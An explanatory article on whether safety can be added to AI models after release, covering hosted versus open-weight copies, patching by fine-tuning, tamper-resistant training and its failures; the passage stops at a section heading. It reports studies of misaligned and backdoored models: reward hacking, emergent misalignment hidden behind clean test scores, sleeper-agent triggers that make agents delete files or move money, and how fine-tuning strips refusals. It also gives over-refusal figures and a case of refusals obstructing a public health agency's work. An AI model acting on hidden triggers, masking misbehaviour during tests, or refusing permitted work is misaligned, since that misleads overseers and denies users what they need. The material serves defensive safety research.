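# Can safety be added to AI models that are already in wide use?

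## What does it mean to add safety after release, and who can still change the model?

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that others adapt to many uses, from chatbots to coding tools. Developers often learn of a flaw in such a model only after release, when millions of people already use it or thousands have copied it. A retrofit is any safety measure added after release, such as more training, a filter around the model, or an end to access. Whether a retrofit works depends on the technique, on who holds the copy that needs fixing, and on whether that person wants the fix.

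### How training makes a model, and what a fix can alter

A language model is a neural network, a program built from layers of simple units whose connections differ in strength. Those strengths are numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. During training, an algorithm compares the model's output with examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The trained model is stored as a set of files. Anyone who has the files can run the model, and can also change it with ordinary training software.

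Developers train AI models in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, such as sample answers that people wrote or answers that people rated. Much of a chatbot's manner comes from fine-tuning, including its habit of declining some requests. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so hardly anyone can afford to repeat pretraining to correct one fault, and most fixes to the weights are some form of further fine-tuning.

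Full fine-tuning can move every weight. A cheaper method freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, a low-rank adapter. The weights sit in large tables, or matrices. Suppose one of them, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes about 16.8 million numbers. The adapter consists of two thin matrices: B, with 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A, with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The model then computes with

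W′ = W + BA

and training changes only A and B. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of W. The 8 is the "rank" that gives the method its name. A developer can send out an adapter as a small file, and the recipient can merge it into the weights or keep it separate. Someone who has kept it separate can also take it off again.

Safety patches can be even smaller. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) train a short prefix that goes in front of every input and steers the model towards the behaviour of a safer one. For Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, the prefix adds 0.003% to the number of parameters. They intend it for vendors who want to ship a fix between major releases, as software companies do.

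How widely a safety fix applies after release depends on how people access the model. Users reach a hosted model only through the provider's servers, using an app or an API (a channel through which other software sends requests). Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies. This difference matters more because advanced open models trail the best proprietary models by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

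### One model, four holders

The developer of a hypothetical model called Alder serves it through an app and an API, licenses it to a cloud company, and has published its weights. Six months after release, researchers find that a certain style of prompt gets Alder to help break into computer systems. The developer trains a fix within a week.

A developer can easily change a model that it offers as its own service. It runs every copy behind the app and the API, so it can replace the weights, put a filter in front of the model, return to an older version or switch the service off without any customer's agreement. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this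 with OpenAI's release of the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which the company could not reverse. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month.

The cloud reseller runs Alder on its own machines for its own customers. Amazon Bedrock, for example, keeps each provider's model in a dedicated account that the provider cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. To fix the weights, the developer therefore has to supply a new version and the reseller has to install it. Oversight also depends on agreement between them. According to AWS's *Data retention*, some providers require human review of customers' inputs and outputs as a condition of access to their models, but Amazon's staff do the reviewing and the provider never sees the content. The reseller can add its own safeguards. It can also increase the number of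 copies that need attention, because a customer who fine-tunes a model on Bedrock gets a private version of it, which AWS's *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI* presents as a privacy feature. A new release of the original won't necessarily repair that version.

Government customers can shut the developer out further. The AI company Anthropic sued the US Department of War for labeling it a supply-chain risk. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge found it undisputed that Anthropic has no access to its Claude models once they are running in national security systems. The government version carries a monitor that records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. The limits on use are purely contractual. A federal appeals court upheld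 a parallel designation on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Suppose an insurance firm downloads Alder, fine-tunes it on claims records and runs the result on its own servers. The firm can change its copy in nearly all the ways the developer could change the original, and nobody else can change that copy. The developer can publish a corrected Alder but, as Bengio and colleagues point out, cannot guarantee that users will adopt the update. The firm's fine-tuning may also have weakened the safety training that Alder came with. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes a routine for organisations in this position. They identify the model family their version descends from, load an adapter extracted once from the safe original of that family, and apply it before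 serving the model. They then ship the patched version or block its release, depending on their own policy.

Finally, a hostile user who has downloaded the same files has the same powers as the insurance firm, and no one else can change their copy without their consent. As Casper and colleagues note, they can easily disable a filter that came with the model. They can also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals or train harmful abilities into it.

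### What people want to add

"Safe" covers at least four different properties, and a fix that supplies one may leave the rest as they were.

The most familiar form of added safety is training the model to refuse harmful requests. This changes how the model responds, but the knowledge behind the refused answer usually stays in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier description of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain in the model, which a little more training can bring back.

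A model that lacks dangerous knowledge may comply with a request and still have nothing useful to offer, so testers measure its accuracy rather than its willingness. O'Brien and colleagues used four-option multiple-choice questions on biology that serves as a proxy for bioweapons knowledge. A model without that knowledge should score about 25% by guessing. But always choosing the longest option scored 46%, and the researchers had to set aside questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Even a model that lacks the knowledge can still get it from a scientific paper that a user pastes into the conversation.

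People may also want assurance that a model has no hidden flaw or bad disposition. A hidden flaw could be a backdoor, which is behaviour that someone trained in and that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. A bad disposition could be a tendency to flatter or deceive. This is probably the hardest of the four properties to establish, since testers see only how the model behaves on the prompts they think to try. Bengio and colleagues also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than it looks. With open-weight models, many parties modify and pass on the files, and any of them could insert a backdoor.

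Monitoring a model in use means checking what goes in and comes out, keeping records, and blocking or reporting what looks dangerous. It is part of the service around the model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California lists three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude: training, safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that customers accept. If someone copied the weights, the copy would keep only the training.

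### Effect, reach, durability and cost

A retrofit's effect is how much it improves behaviour on the copy where someone installs it. For refusals, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model complies with. Its counterpart is over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses or a filter blocks.

Suppose testers send Alder 200 harmful requests and it complies with 60, an attack success rate of 30%. After the patch it complies with 10, or 5%. They also send 500 harmless requests, of which Alder refuses 10 (2%) before the patch and 60 (12%) after it. In this test the patch prevents 50 harmful answers and adds 50 needless refusals, but harmful requests make up a much smaller share of real traffic. If one request in a thousand is harmful, then in a million requests the patch prevents 250 harmful answers and causes 99,900 more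 refusals of harmless requests. That might still be worthwhile if the harmful answers would help someone build a serious weapon, but not if they would only be mildly rude.

An attack success rate also means little without the number of tries. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers could still bypass safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of just under 7% per attempt would produce that figure. On the same assumption, Alder's 5% would become about 40% over ten tries (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures and some requests are harder than others, so these calculations are only a guide to how quickly a small rate grows.

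Whether a request is harmless depends on who is asking, so a refusal that protects the public from an anonymous user can obstruct a public health laboratory. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to loosen the model's restrictions for the agency's purposes.

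Reach is the share of running copies and descendants that the retrofit changes. A descendant is a model that someone made from the original by fine-tuning, merging or editing its weights. The retrofit can reach all of them within hours if the model runs only on the provider's machines. Reach often can't be measured for open weights, because nobody has a full list of the copies.

A safeguard's durability is how much additional training or other tampering it can survive. Researchers commonly measure it in fine-tuning steps, each of which updates the model's weights using a small batch of examples. Casper and colleagues warn that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a safeguard that survives that many may still be cheap to defeat. Durability also matters when nobody is attacking the model, because organisations routinely fine-tune models on harmless internal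 data, and that alone can undo some safeguards.

Cost includes the computing and labour a fix requires and any loss in the model's usefulness. Filters need extra computation on every request. Removing knowledge of dangerous biology can also remove some legitimate biology. Over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests, is also a cost, so a reported effect is incomplete without a figure for those requests.

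### Cooperative and adversarial holders

The insurance firm and the hostile user started with identical files. The same patch can work well for the firm, because its attackers don't control its copy of the model, yet do nothing about the hostile user, who controls their own copy and can leave the patch out.

A cooperative holder wants the fix, installs it and leaves it in place. The threat comes from customers, who can type whatever they like but cannot change the weights. *Safety Direction Adapter* assumes this setting, with attackers who are end users working through an ordinary chat or tool interface. The result that matters here is a low attack success rate. The patch would be easy to remove, but that hardly matters because nobody who could remove it has a reason to.

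An adversarial holder is an attacker who controls the weights. Their easiest option is to decline the patch and keep using the file they already have, which still works as it did at release. If they have only a patched version, they can remove a separate component such as a prefix or an adapter. If the fix is in the weights themselves, they have to train it away. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that anti-tampering work can at best make this laborious.

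Durability is therefore less useful after release than one might expect. However hard a patch is to remove, it does not stop someone who kept the unpatched original. It does help with people who arrive later and find only the new version, and with cooperative holders who continue to fine-tune the model. Durability is fully effective against determined misuse only if the safeguard was in place before the first download. Publishing a fix can also create a risk. *Safety Direction Adapter* acknowledges that the safety directions it extracts, which are patterns in a model's internal activity, have a dual use, presumably because someone could subtract them from a model instead of adding them.

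Many holders are likely to be neither cooperative nor hostile. For example, a small company might have installed Alder a year ago, forgotten which version it runs, and never heard of the fix. Its unpatched copy reduces the patch's reach just as a hostile user's does, but a notice, a legal duty or an automatic update could still get it patched.

Hosted and open-weight models need different tests. For a hosted model, attacks through the chat window cover much of what an outsider can do, but a provider that offers fine-tuning must test that too. For an open-weight model, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats harm after malicious fine-tuning as part of any worst-case assessment, so testers have to attack the weights before release. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, for which anyone had reported such a test.

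## Can further training fix how a released model behaves?

Further training can stop a released model from giving most of the bad answers its developer knows about, often after a few hours' work. It less reliably removes whatever produced those answers. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, some retrained models passed the usual safety tests but still misbehaved in settings the tests did not cover.

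### From a bug report to a new version

Alder, the hypothetical model, helps people break into computer systems if they phrase the request in a certain way. To try to fix this, its developer first collects prompts that cause the failure. The researchers' report contains some, and testers can write variants so that Alder doesn't just learn to recognise the reported wording. Someone then writes the answer Alder should give to each prompt. Alder should refuse to help someone exploit a flaw in a hospital's network, but it should give a full answer to an administrator who asks how to fix that flaw. Training on refusals alone could teach Alder to refuse anything about security.

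The developer mixes safety examples with ordinary chats and coding tasks so that the model keeps its other abilities. The safety examples should come from the setting where the failure occurs, because general ones may not carry over to it. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless research data made four models behave worse in a privacy-sensitive setting. Adding 500 to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably prevent this, even when they outnumbered the task examples four to one.

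The simplest way to train on the collected answers is supervised fine-tuning, which minimises this loss:

L_SFT(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Here x is a prompt, y is the wanted answer, and yₜ is the answer's t-th token (a word or piece of a word). The model with weights θ gives that token the probability π_θ, based on the prompt and the tokens before it. The sum runs over every token of every example. A token given a probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the loss, and one given 90% adds 0.1, so lowering the loss makes the wanted answers more likely.

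Supervised fine-tuning never shows the model which answer to stop giving. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does, by training on pairs of answers to the same prompt:

L_DPO(θ) = −E[ log σ( β [ log(π_θ(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π_θ(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] ) ]

Here y⁺ is the wanted answer and y⁻ is the rejected one. π₀ is a frozen copy of the model made before this training, so each fraction measures how much more or less likely an answer has become. β is a positive constant that scales the comparison, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and E is the average over all pairs.

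At the start, π_θ and π₀ are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training makes Alder's refusal e⁵ (about 150) times as likely as before and the harmful answer e¹⁵ (about 3 million) times less likely. Small changes in each token's probability can produce factors this large, because they multiply across an answer that can run to hundreds of tokens. The inner bracket is now 5 + 15 = 20. Multiplying by β = 0.1 gives 2, σ(2) is 0.88, and the loss falls to 0.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it can fall even when the wanted answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

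Before release, the developer looks for regressions, meaning things that used to work and no longer do. It tests Alder on failures held back from training, harmless prompts that resemble them, general ability, and every earlier safety fix. If the results are good enough, it switches the hosted service to the new version and publishes the new weights.

### A patch in front of the input

Arif and colleagues propose a learned prefix that is trained with both losses while the model's weights stay frozen. The prefix consists of 50 vectors placed at the start of the input, where tokens would normally go, but the vectors need not correspond to any words. For Llama-2-7B, they contain about 200,000 numbers in total.

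A safer reference model provides examples of the wanted behaviour. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning adjusts the prefix until the original model imitates the reference model's answers. In the second, DPO uses those answers as preferred examples and the original model's answers as rejected ones. Both stages were necessary, because supervised fine-tuning alone left toxicity close to its original level, while DPO alone lowered toxicity but made the text much less fluent.

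This procedure needs only the reference model's text, so the reference can belong to another model family or be available only through an API. Training the toxicity patch for Llama-2-7B took 1,079 examples and about 1.7 GPU-hours. The patch file is 4.71 MB, compared with about 13 GB for the full model.

Arif and colleagues tested prefixes against toxic text, gender bias and harmful requests. For toxicity, the reference models were public "detoxified" versions of the same models. For bias, the researchers trained reference models to avoid gendered language, and for harmful requests they trained them on safe refusals.

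| Test | Model | Original | With prefix | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that drew at least one toxic continuation | Llama-2-7B | 92.5% | 18.3% | 26.7% |
| Same | Llama-3-8B | 85.8% | 23.3% | 17.5% |
| Same | Aya-23-8B | 88.3% | 1.7% | 7.5% |
| Sentences containing a gendered word | Llama-2-7B | 29% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful requests answered | Mistral-7B | 70% | 0% | 0% |

Before the drop from 70% to 0%, the researchers had fine-tuned Mistral on ordinary instructions, which made it unusually compliant. They report no test of over-refusal, and a model that refused everything would also score 0%. A model can also do well on the bias score by writing blandly. In the printed examples, a patched Vicuna model (an open-weight chatbot) completed "My friend likes gray color, and" and "My friend likes collecting, and" with almost the same sentence about a sociable person who enjoys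 travelling.

The effect on general knowledge varied by model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the two Llama models lost at most 0.6 percentage points with the toxicity prefix. Aya-23, whose toxicity fell the most, fell from 49.4% to 44.0% on the exam.

Adding more fixes weakened the first one. In a separate test on Llama-2-7B, a prefix trained against toxicity cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 100% to 43%. Training the same prefix further against gender bias raised the share to 58%, even though the researchers mixed toxicity examples into the new training. A third round, on harmful requests, raised it to 85%. When they instead trained a separate prefix for each problem, the share was 93% with the prefixes used together and 99% with them averaged. A vendor that adds a fix in this way would have to retest all the earlier ones.

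### How deep the change goes

Three older studies suggest why retraining can change a model's answers without changing much inside the model. Newer work supports parts of each but shows that the outcome depends on the training method.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied fine-tuning in small models whose inner workings they could inspect. One model could count how often a certain letter occurred in a string. They fine-tuned it to count a different letter, using strings in which the two counts always differed by the same amount. The model could therefore get the right answer by counting the old letter and adding a constant. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition a wrapper. They could often remove it and restore the original ability by deleting a few weights or neurons. A little further training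 on the original task also revived abilities that seemed lost. They found supporting evidence in a language model trained on simple children's stories, though that model is much simpler than a commercial chatbot.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the base versions, which had only been pretrained. They found that safety training had changed the models' predictions on harmful answers mostly at the first few tokens. The safety-trained Llama began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers started the base Llama's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% without any safety training.

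As Qi and colleagues supplied more of the opening tokens of a harmful answer, safety-trained models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%. The researchers suggest that the training data is partly responsible, since people who write example answers do not normally start to explain how to build a bomb and then refuse.

In later theoretical work, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) both argue that the training signal is strongest at the early tokens. Once an answer begins "I cannot", the rest of the refusal is already likely, so training has little left to correct.

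However, developers can train for deeper refusals. Qi and colleagues made a model more resistant to several attacks by adding training examples that begin with a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a staged form of DPO that suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard DPO between the 20th and 100th tokens (an average of 9.0, compared with 3.3). *SAVeR²* (2026) trained models that reason before they answer. On safety prompts, the trained models' predictions differed greatly from the base model's throughout the reasoning and the answer, but on general prompts they barely changed.

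The evidence from inside models is also more mixed than the word "wrapper" implies. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harm inside a model become clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, so a model can detect harm and still continue the answer. Some researchers have traced refusals to small parts of particular models, but the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that this does not mean safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

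Another explanation is that safety training uses far less data than pretraining. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji and colleagues (2024) treat training as data compression, in which a model that has learned a dataset well can encode it in less space. When further training disturbs the model, it loses its fit to the small set of safety examples sooner than its fit to the enormous pretraining set. They call this tendency elasticity and found that it grows with model size and the amount of pretraining data. Because of the cost, they did not track it throughout a model's training.

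According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), their theory predicts that the further safety training moves a model, the faster the model will revert under later training, which is a problem for anyone who wants a stronger patch. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the process as the opposing effects of the new training data and a "rebound force", whose strength depends partly on how narrow the trained behaviour is.

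However, a model does not always drift back. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. According to *ClawSafety* (2026), the agents' safety training survived later training to be helpful. Drift matters mainly when someone trains the model again, so a developer that serves one fixed version of Alder need not worry about it.

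### Training away a bad disposition

Alder's flaw concerns one type of request, but a bad disposition can show up in answers to almost anything. Researchers can now produce such a disposition on purpose. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They named this emergent misalignment.

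Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and then reversed it with little data. They took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous case. Training on the same amount of correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original fault, reduced them to 0.5%.

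They also proposed a mechanism. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into distinct features, they found one feature that responds to speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the normal GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it suppressed the malice in the misaligned versions. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models, and by adjusting them brought the misaligned models' rates of misalignment almost back to normal. If the insecure code mainly amplifies a character the model learned in pretraining, training on a few good examples may be enough to suppress it again.

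On a wider set of tests, retraining reduced every bad behaviour, but some had not returned to normal after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that unrelated data may mostly stop bad behaviour from spreading to other topics, while data from the same field does more to undo the original training. They warn against assuming that light retraining would work on other kinds of misalignment.

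Later results differ on how easy the reversal is. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built 12 datasets by combining three subjects with four tasks, such as giving advice or summarising. They used one dataset at a time to misalign open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, then retrained the models on good answers from each of the 12. Most combinations brought misalignment close to zero on a test covering 29 subjects, so the corrective data did not have to match the data that caused the misalignment.

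In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that a misaligned model's rapid recovery was mostly due to the length of the answers used to retrain it. They had misaligned the open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B by training it on risky financial advice. Just 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to realign it, and it stayed aligned when they tried to misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. With the lengths matched, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the retrained model again.

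This result comes from only one model, so it does not overturn Wang's and Askin's findings. But it means a developer should match its corrective answers to the bad ones in style and length before concluding that the content of the corrective answers changed the model's behavior.

Emergent misalignment may also be less common than early papers implied. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping fine-tuning early usually avoided it while keeping over 90% of performance on the intended task. Early stopping helps a company that is about to fine-tune a model, but not one that has already released the fine-tuned model.

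### When the tests miss what is left

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more realistic case, in which models became misaligned through reward hacking, or learning to cheat on the tasks used to score them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Anthropic team then gave the models ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts, using reinforcement learning to reward the answers that people prefer. Misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model worked as an agent.

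Dubiński and colleagues found a smaller version of this problem in GPT-4o. They trained it on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. After all 10,000, it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when they added a standing instruction to format answers as Python strings, which resembled the insecure code, the rate was ten times higher. It was still only 0.41%, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The retraining had removed most of the problem, but the standard questions made the model look fully fixed.

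The gap was much wider when the good and bad examples were in the same training set. With 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% under the coding instruction (31.2% for GPT-4.1). A developer that had overlooked some bad examples in its data could therefore release a model that did very well on tests but still misbehaved when cued. The cue can also be an everyday topic. After training on recipes in which the fish dishes, 20% of the total, were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but gave them 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

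These results suggest that, to check whether a patch has removed a flaw or only hidden it, testers should include cues from the data that caused the flaw and kinds of tasks that the corrective data left out. If the bad behaviour returns in those tests, the patch has only suppressed it elsewhere. Evidence from inside the model can also help. When Wang and colleagues made 5% of the training data bad, the feature for dubious characters became more active, although behavioural tests still showed 0% misalignment.

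But this requires knowing where the flaw came from. Dubiński and colleagues point out that people without that knowledge are unlikely to guess the right cues, and that trying every possible cue may not be practical. Alder's developer can search its training records, which a company that downloaded Alder does not have.

### Retraining a model with a backdoor

A deliberate backdoor is a harder version of the same problem, because whoever planted it can choose a trigger that no tester would think of. The best-known evidence is the 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiment, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave maliciously only when a trigger was present. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to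 provoke failures. This last method may even have made the models better at recognising the trigger.

Huang and colleagues got more encouraging results with agents based on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model. They planted backdoors that made an agent delete a file, change a password or transfer money when it encountered a trigger, such as the name of a certain city or a request in French. The defender knew neither the trigger nor the action, so the defender planted a second backdoor and then trained the agent to behave normally when the second backdoor's trigger appeared, hoping that this would remove the unknown backdoor too.

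Planting the defender's second backdoor alone erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the others, the original survived wholly or partly, or its trigger began to set off the defender's planted action instead. Training away the defender's backdoor then removed nearly all the original backdoors that remained. With one version of this training, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs, and the agents' success at ordinary tasks fell by about four percentage points. Another version taught the agent to point out the trigger and decline the malicious action, and it kept the attack's success below 5% in 14 of 18 runs.

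An attacker can make backdoors harder to remove by planting several at once. When a model had two to four, planting the defender's backdoor erased only about 36% of them, though the full procedure still cleared 19 of 21.

Even where the malicious action had disappeared, the researchers found traces of the original trigger in the model's middle layers. They had removed the connection between recognising the trigger and acting on it, but the model kept some ability to recognise it. The researchers had not designed their backdoors to withstand retraining, but they cite Cui and colleagues (2026), who study backdoors that an attacker builds to survive several rounds of fine-tuning.

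## Can a fix be made hard to train away?

Developers can make a model harder to retrain for harmful purposes, but the hardening methods that outsiders have tested thoroughly all failed against determined fine-tuning. Some still reduce the damage from mild or accidental fine-tuning. Several also make the model noticeably worse at ordinary tasks.

### Training against a simulated attacker

In ordinary safety training, developers judge a model by how it behaves at release. A hardened model also has to behave well after someone has fine-tuned it to be harmful. Suppose Alder's developer has two patched versions of the model that each comply with 2% of harmful requests. After 64 steps of harmful fine-tuning, one complies with 80% and the other with 30%. The developer should publish the more resistant version, but can only identify it by running the harmful fine-tuning on both.

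Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, built the attack into the training. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and looks for weights θ that minimise

λ_T · E[ L_T(A(θ)) ] + λ_K · L_K(θ)

Here A is a simulated attack, and A(θ) is the set of weights it produces. L_T is low if the attacked model is still safe, and E averages it over many attacks. L_K is low if the unattacked model still predicts ordinary text well and its internal activity on that text has hardly changed. The constants λ_T and λ_K set how much each goal counts.

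TAR runs one training loop inside another. The inner loop copies the current weights, fine-tunes the copy on harmful data for 64 steps and measures how unsafe the copy has become. The outer loop uses that measurement to adjust the original weights, then discards the copy and starts again. In the experiments on dangerous knowledge, the outer loop ran 750 times. It may not be feasible to calculate exactly how each original weight affects the result of a 64-step attack, so TAR calculates the correction for the attacked copy and applies it to the original.

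The choice of L_T made a large difference. When the researchers chose it to make the attacker's training loss as high as possible, they only delayed the attack. The loss shot up during the first few steps of the simulated attack and then fell again. For dangerous knowledge, they got better results by rewarding entropy, which is high when the attacked model spreads its predictions evenly over many possible next tokens. With this choice, the simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any step. For refusals, they used the DPO loss.

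TAR was tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using multiple-choice questions as a proxy for weapons knowledge. Guessing scores 25% on these questions. The scores after tampering are averages over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long.

| Subject | No safeguard | TAR before tampering | TAR after tampering | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
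| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

With four other safeguards, the same attacks raised the biosecurity score back to between 61% and 66%. TAR therefore looked like a breakthrough, although it lowered the model's general knowledge score by about 11 percentage points on average. It did less to protect refusals. After tampering, the TAR model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Tamirisa and colleagues also reported that TAR was less reliable against fine-tuning with small adapters and against some training settings that the simulated attacks had not included.

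### Changing what happens inside the model

Other methods don't simulate fine-tuning at all. Circuit breaking, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tries to disrupt the internal activity that leads to a harmful answer. It trains the model on two sets of text with a two-part loss:

L = c_s · max(0, cos(h₀(x_s), h(x_s))) + c_r · ‖h₀(x_r) − h(x_r)‖

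The harmful text is x_s and the harmless text is x_r. For each text, h₀ is a list of numbers representing the internal activity of a frozen copy of the original model, and h is the corresponding list for the model in training. The cosine of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

The two models start out identical, so the cosine is 1 and the second part of the loss, which penalises any change in the activity on harmless text, is 0. Training then reroutes the activity on harmful text until it is at right angles to the original, where the first part of the loss reaches 0 and has no further effect. Training begins with all the weight on the first part and gradually shifts it until the two parts count equally at the end. If the method works, a model that starts a harmful answer can't continue it coherently.

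Circuit breaking worked very well against jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get around a model's refusals. Across ten test conditions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average attack success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and its conversation score barely changed. But these tests didn't change the model's weights. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a circuit-broken Llama 3 to be harmful, it complied with 84.8% of harmful requests, more than the ordinary version. The method therefore suits a hosted Alder, whose users can't change the weights, much better than a downloaded one.

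Latent adversarial training also works on internal activity. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) treats the model as two parts, f, which turns text into internal activity, and g, which turns that activity into an answer. The training problem is roughly

minimise over θ: Σ L( g_θ( f_θ(xᵢ) + δᵢ ), yᵢ ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

For each prompt xᵢ, an automated attacker looks for a disturbance δᵢ that pushes the model towards a harmful answer. The model then learns to give the safe answer yᵢ despite the disturbance. The limit ε keeps the disturbance small, since a large enough one would make any answer impossible. The hope is that this training will also help the model cope with failures that nobody wrote prompts for. However, fine-tuning can change a model far more than these small disturbances do.

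Self-destructing models take their name from a 2023 paper by Henderson and colleagues. The aim is for harmful fine-tuning to ruin the model's general ability, which leaves the attacker with something useless. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe a recent version called SEAM. Its main loss is the cosine between two gradients:

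L_SD = cos( ∇L_harm, ∇L_benign )

A gradient points in the direction that raises a loss fastest, so fine-tuning moves the weights the opposite way. For a small step of size η on harmful data, the loss on harmless data changes by about −η (∇L_harm · ∇L_benign). Suppose both gradients have length 1, η is 0.1 and SEAM has lowered the cosine of the angle between them to −0.8. One step then lowers the harmful loss by about 0.1 and raises the harmless loss by about 0.08, so the model gets worse at ordinary work almost as fast as it gets better at harmful work. SEAM's loss also has a term that moves the model away from harmful answers and one that trains it to refuse. The calculation holds only near the released weights, and SEAM's loss doesn't control how the gradients line up after hundreds of fine-tuning steps.

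### Other researchers repeat the tests

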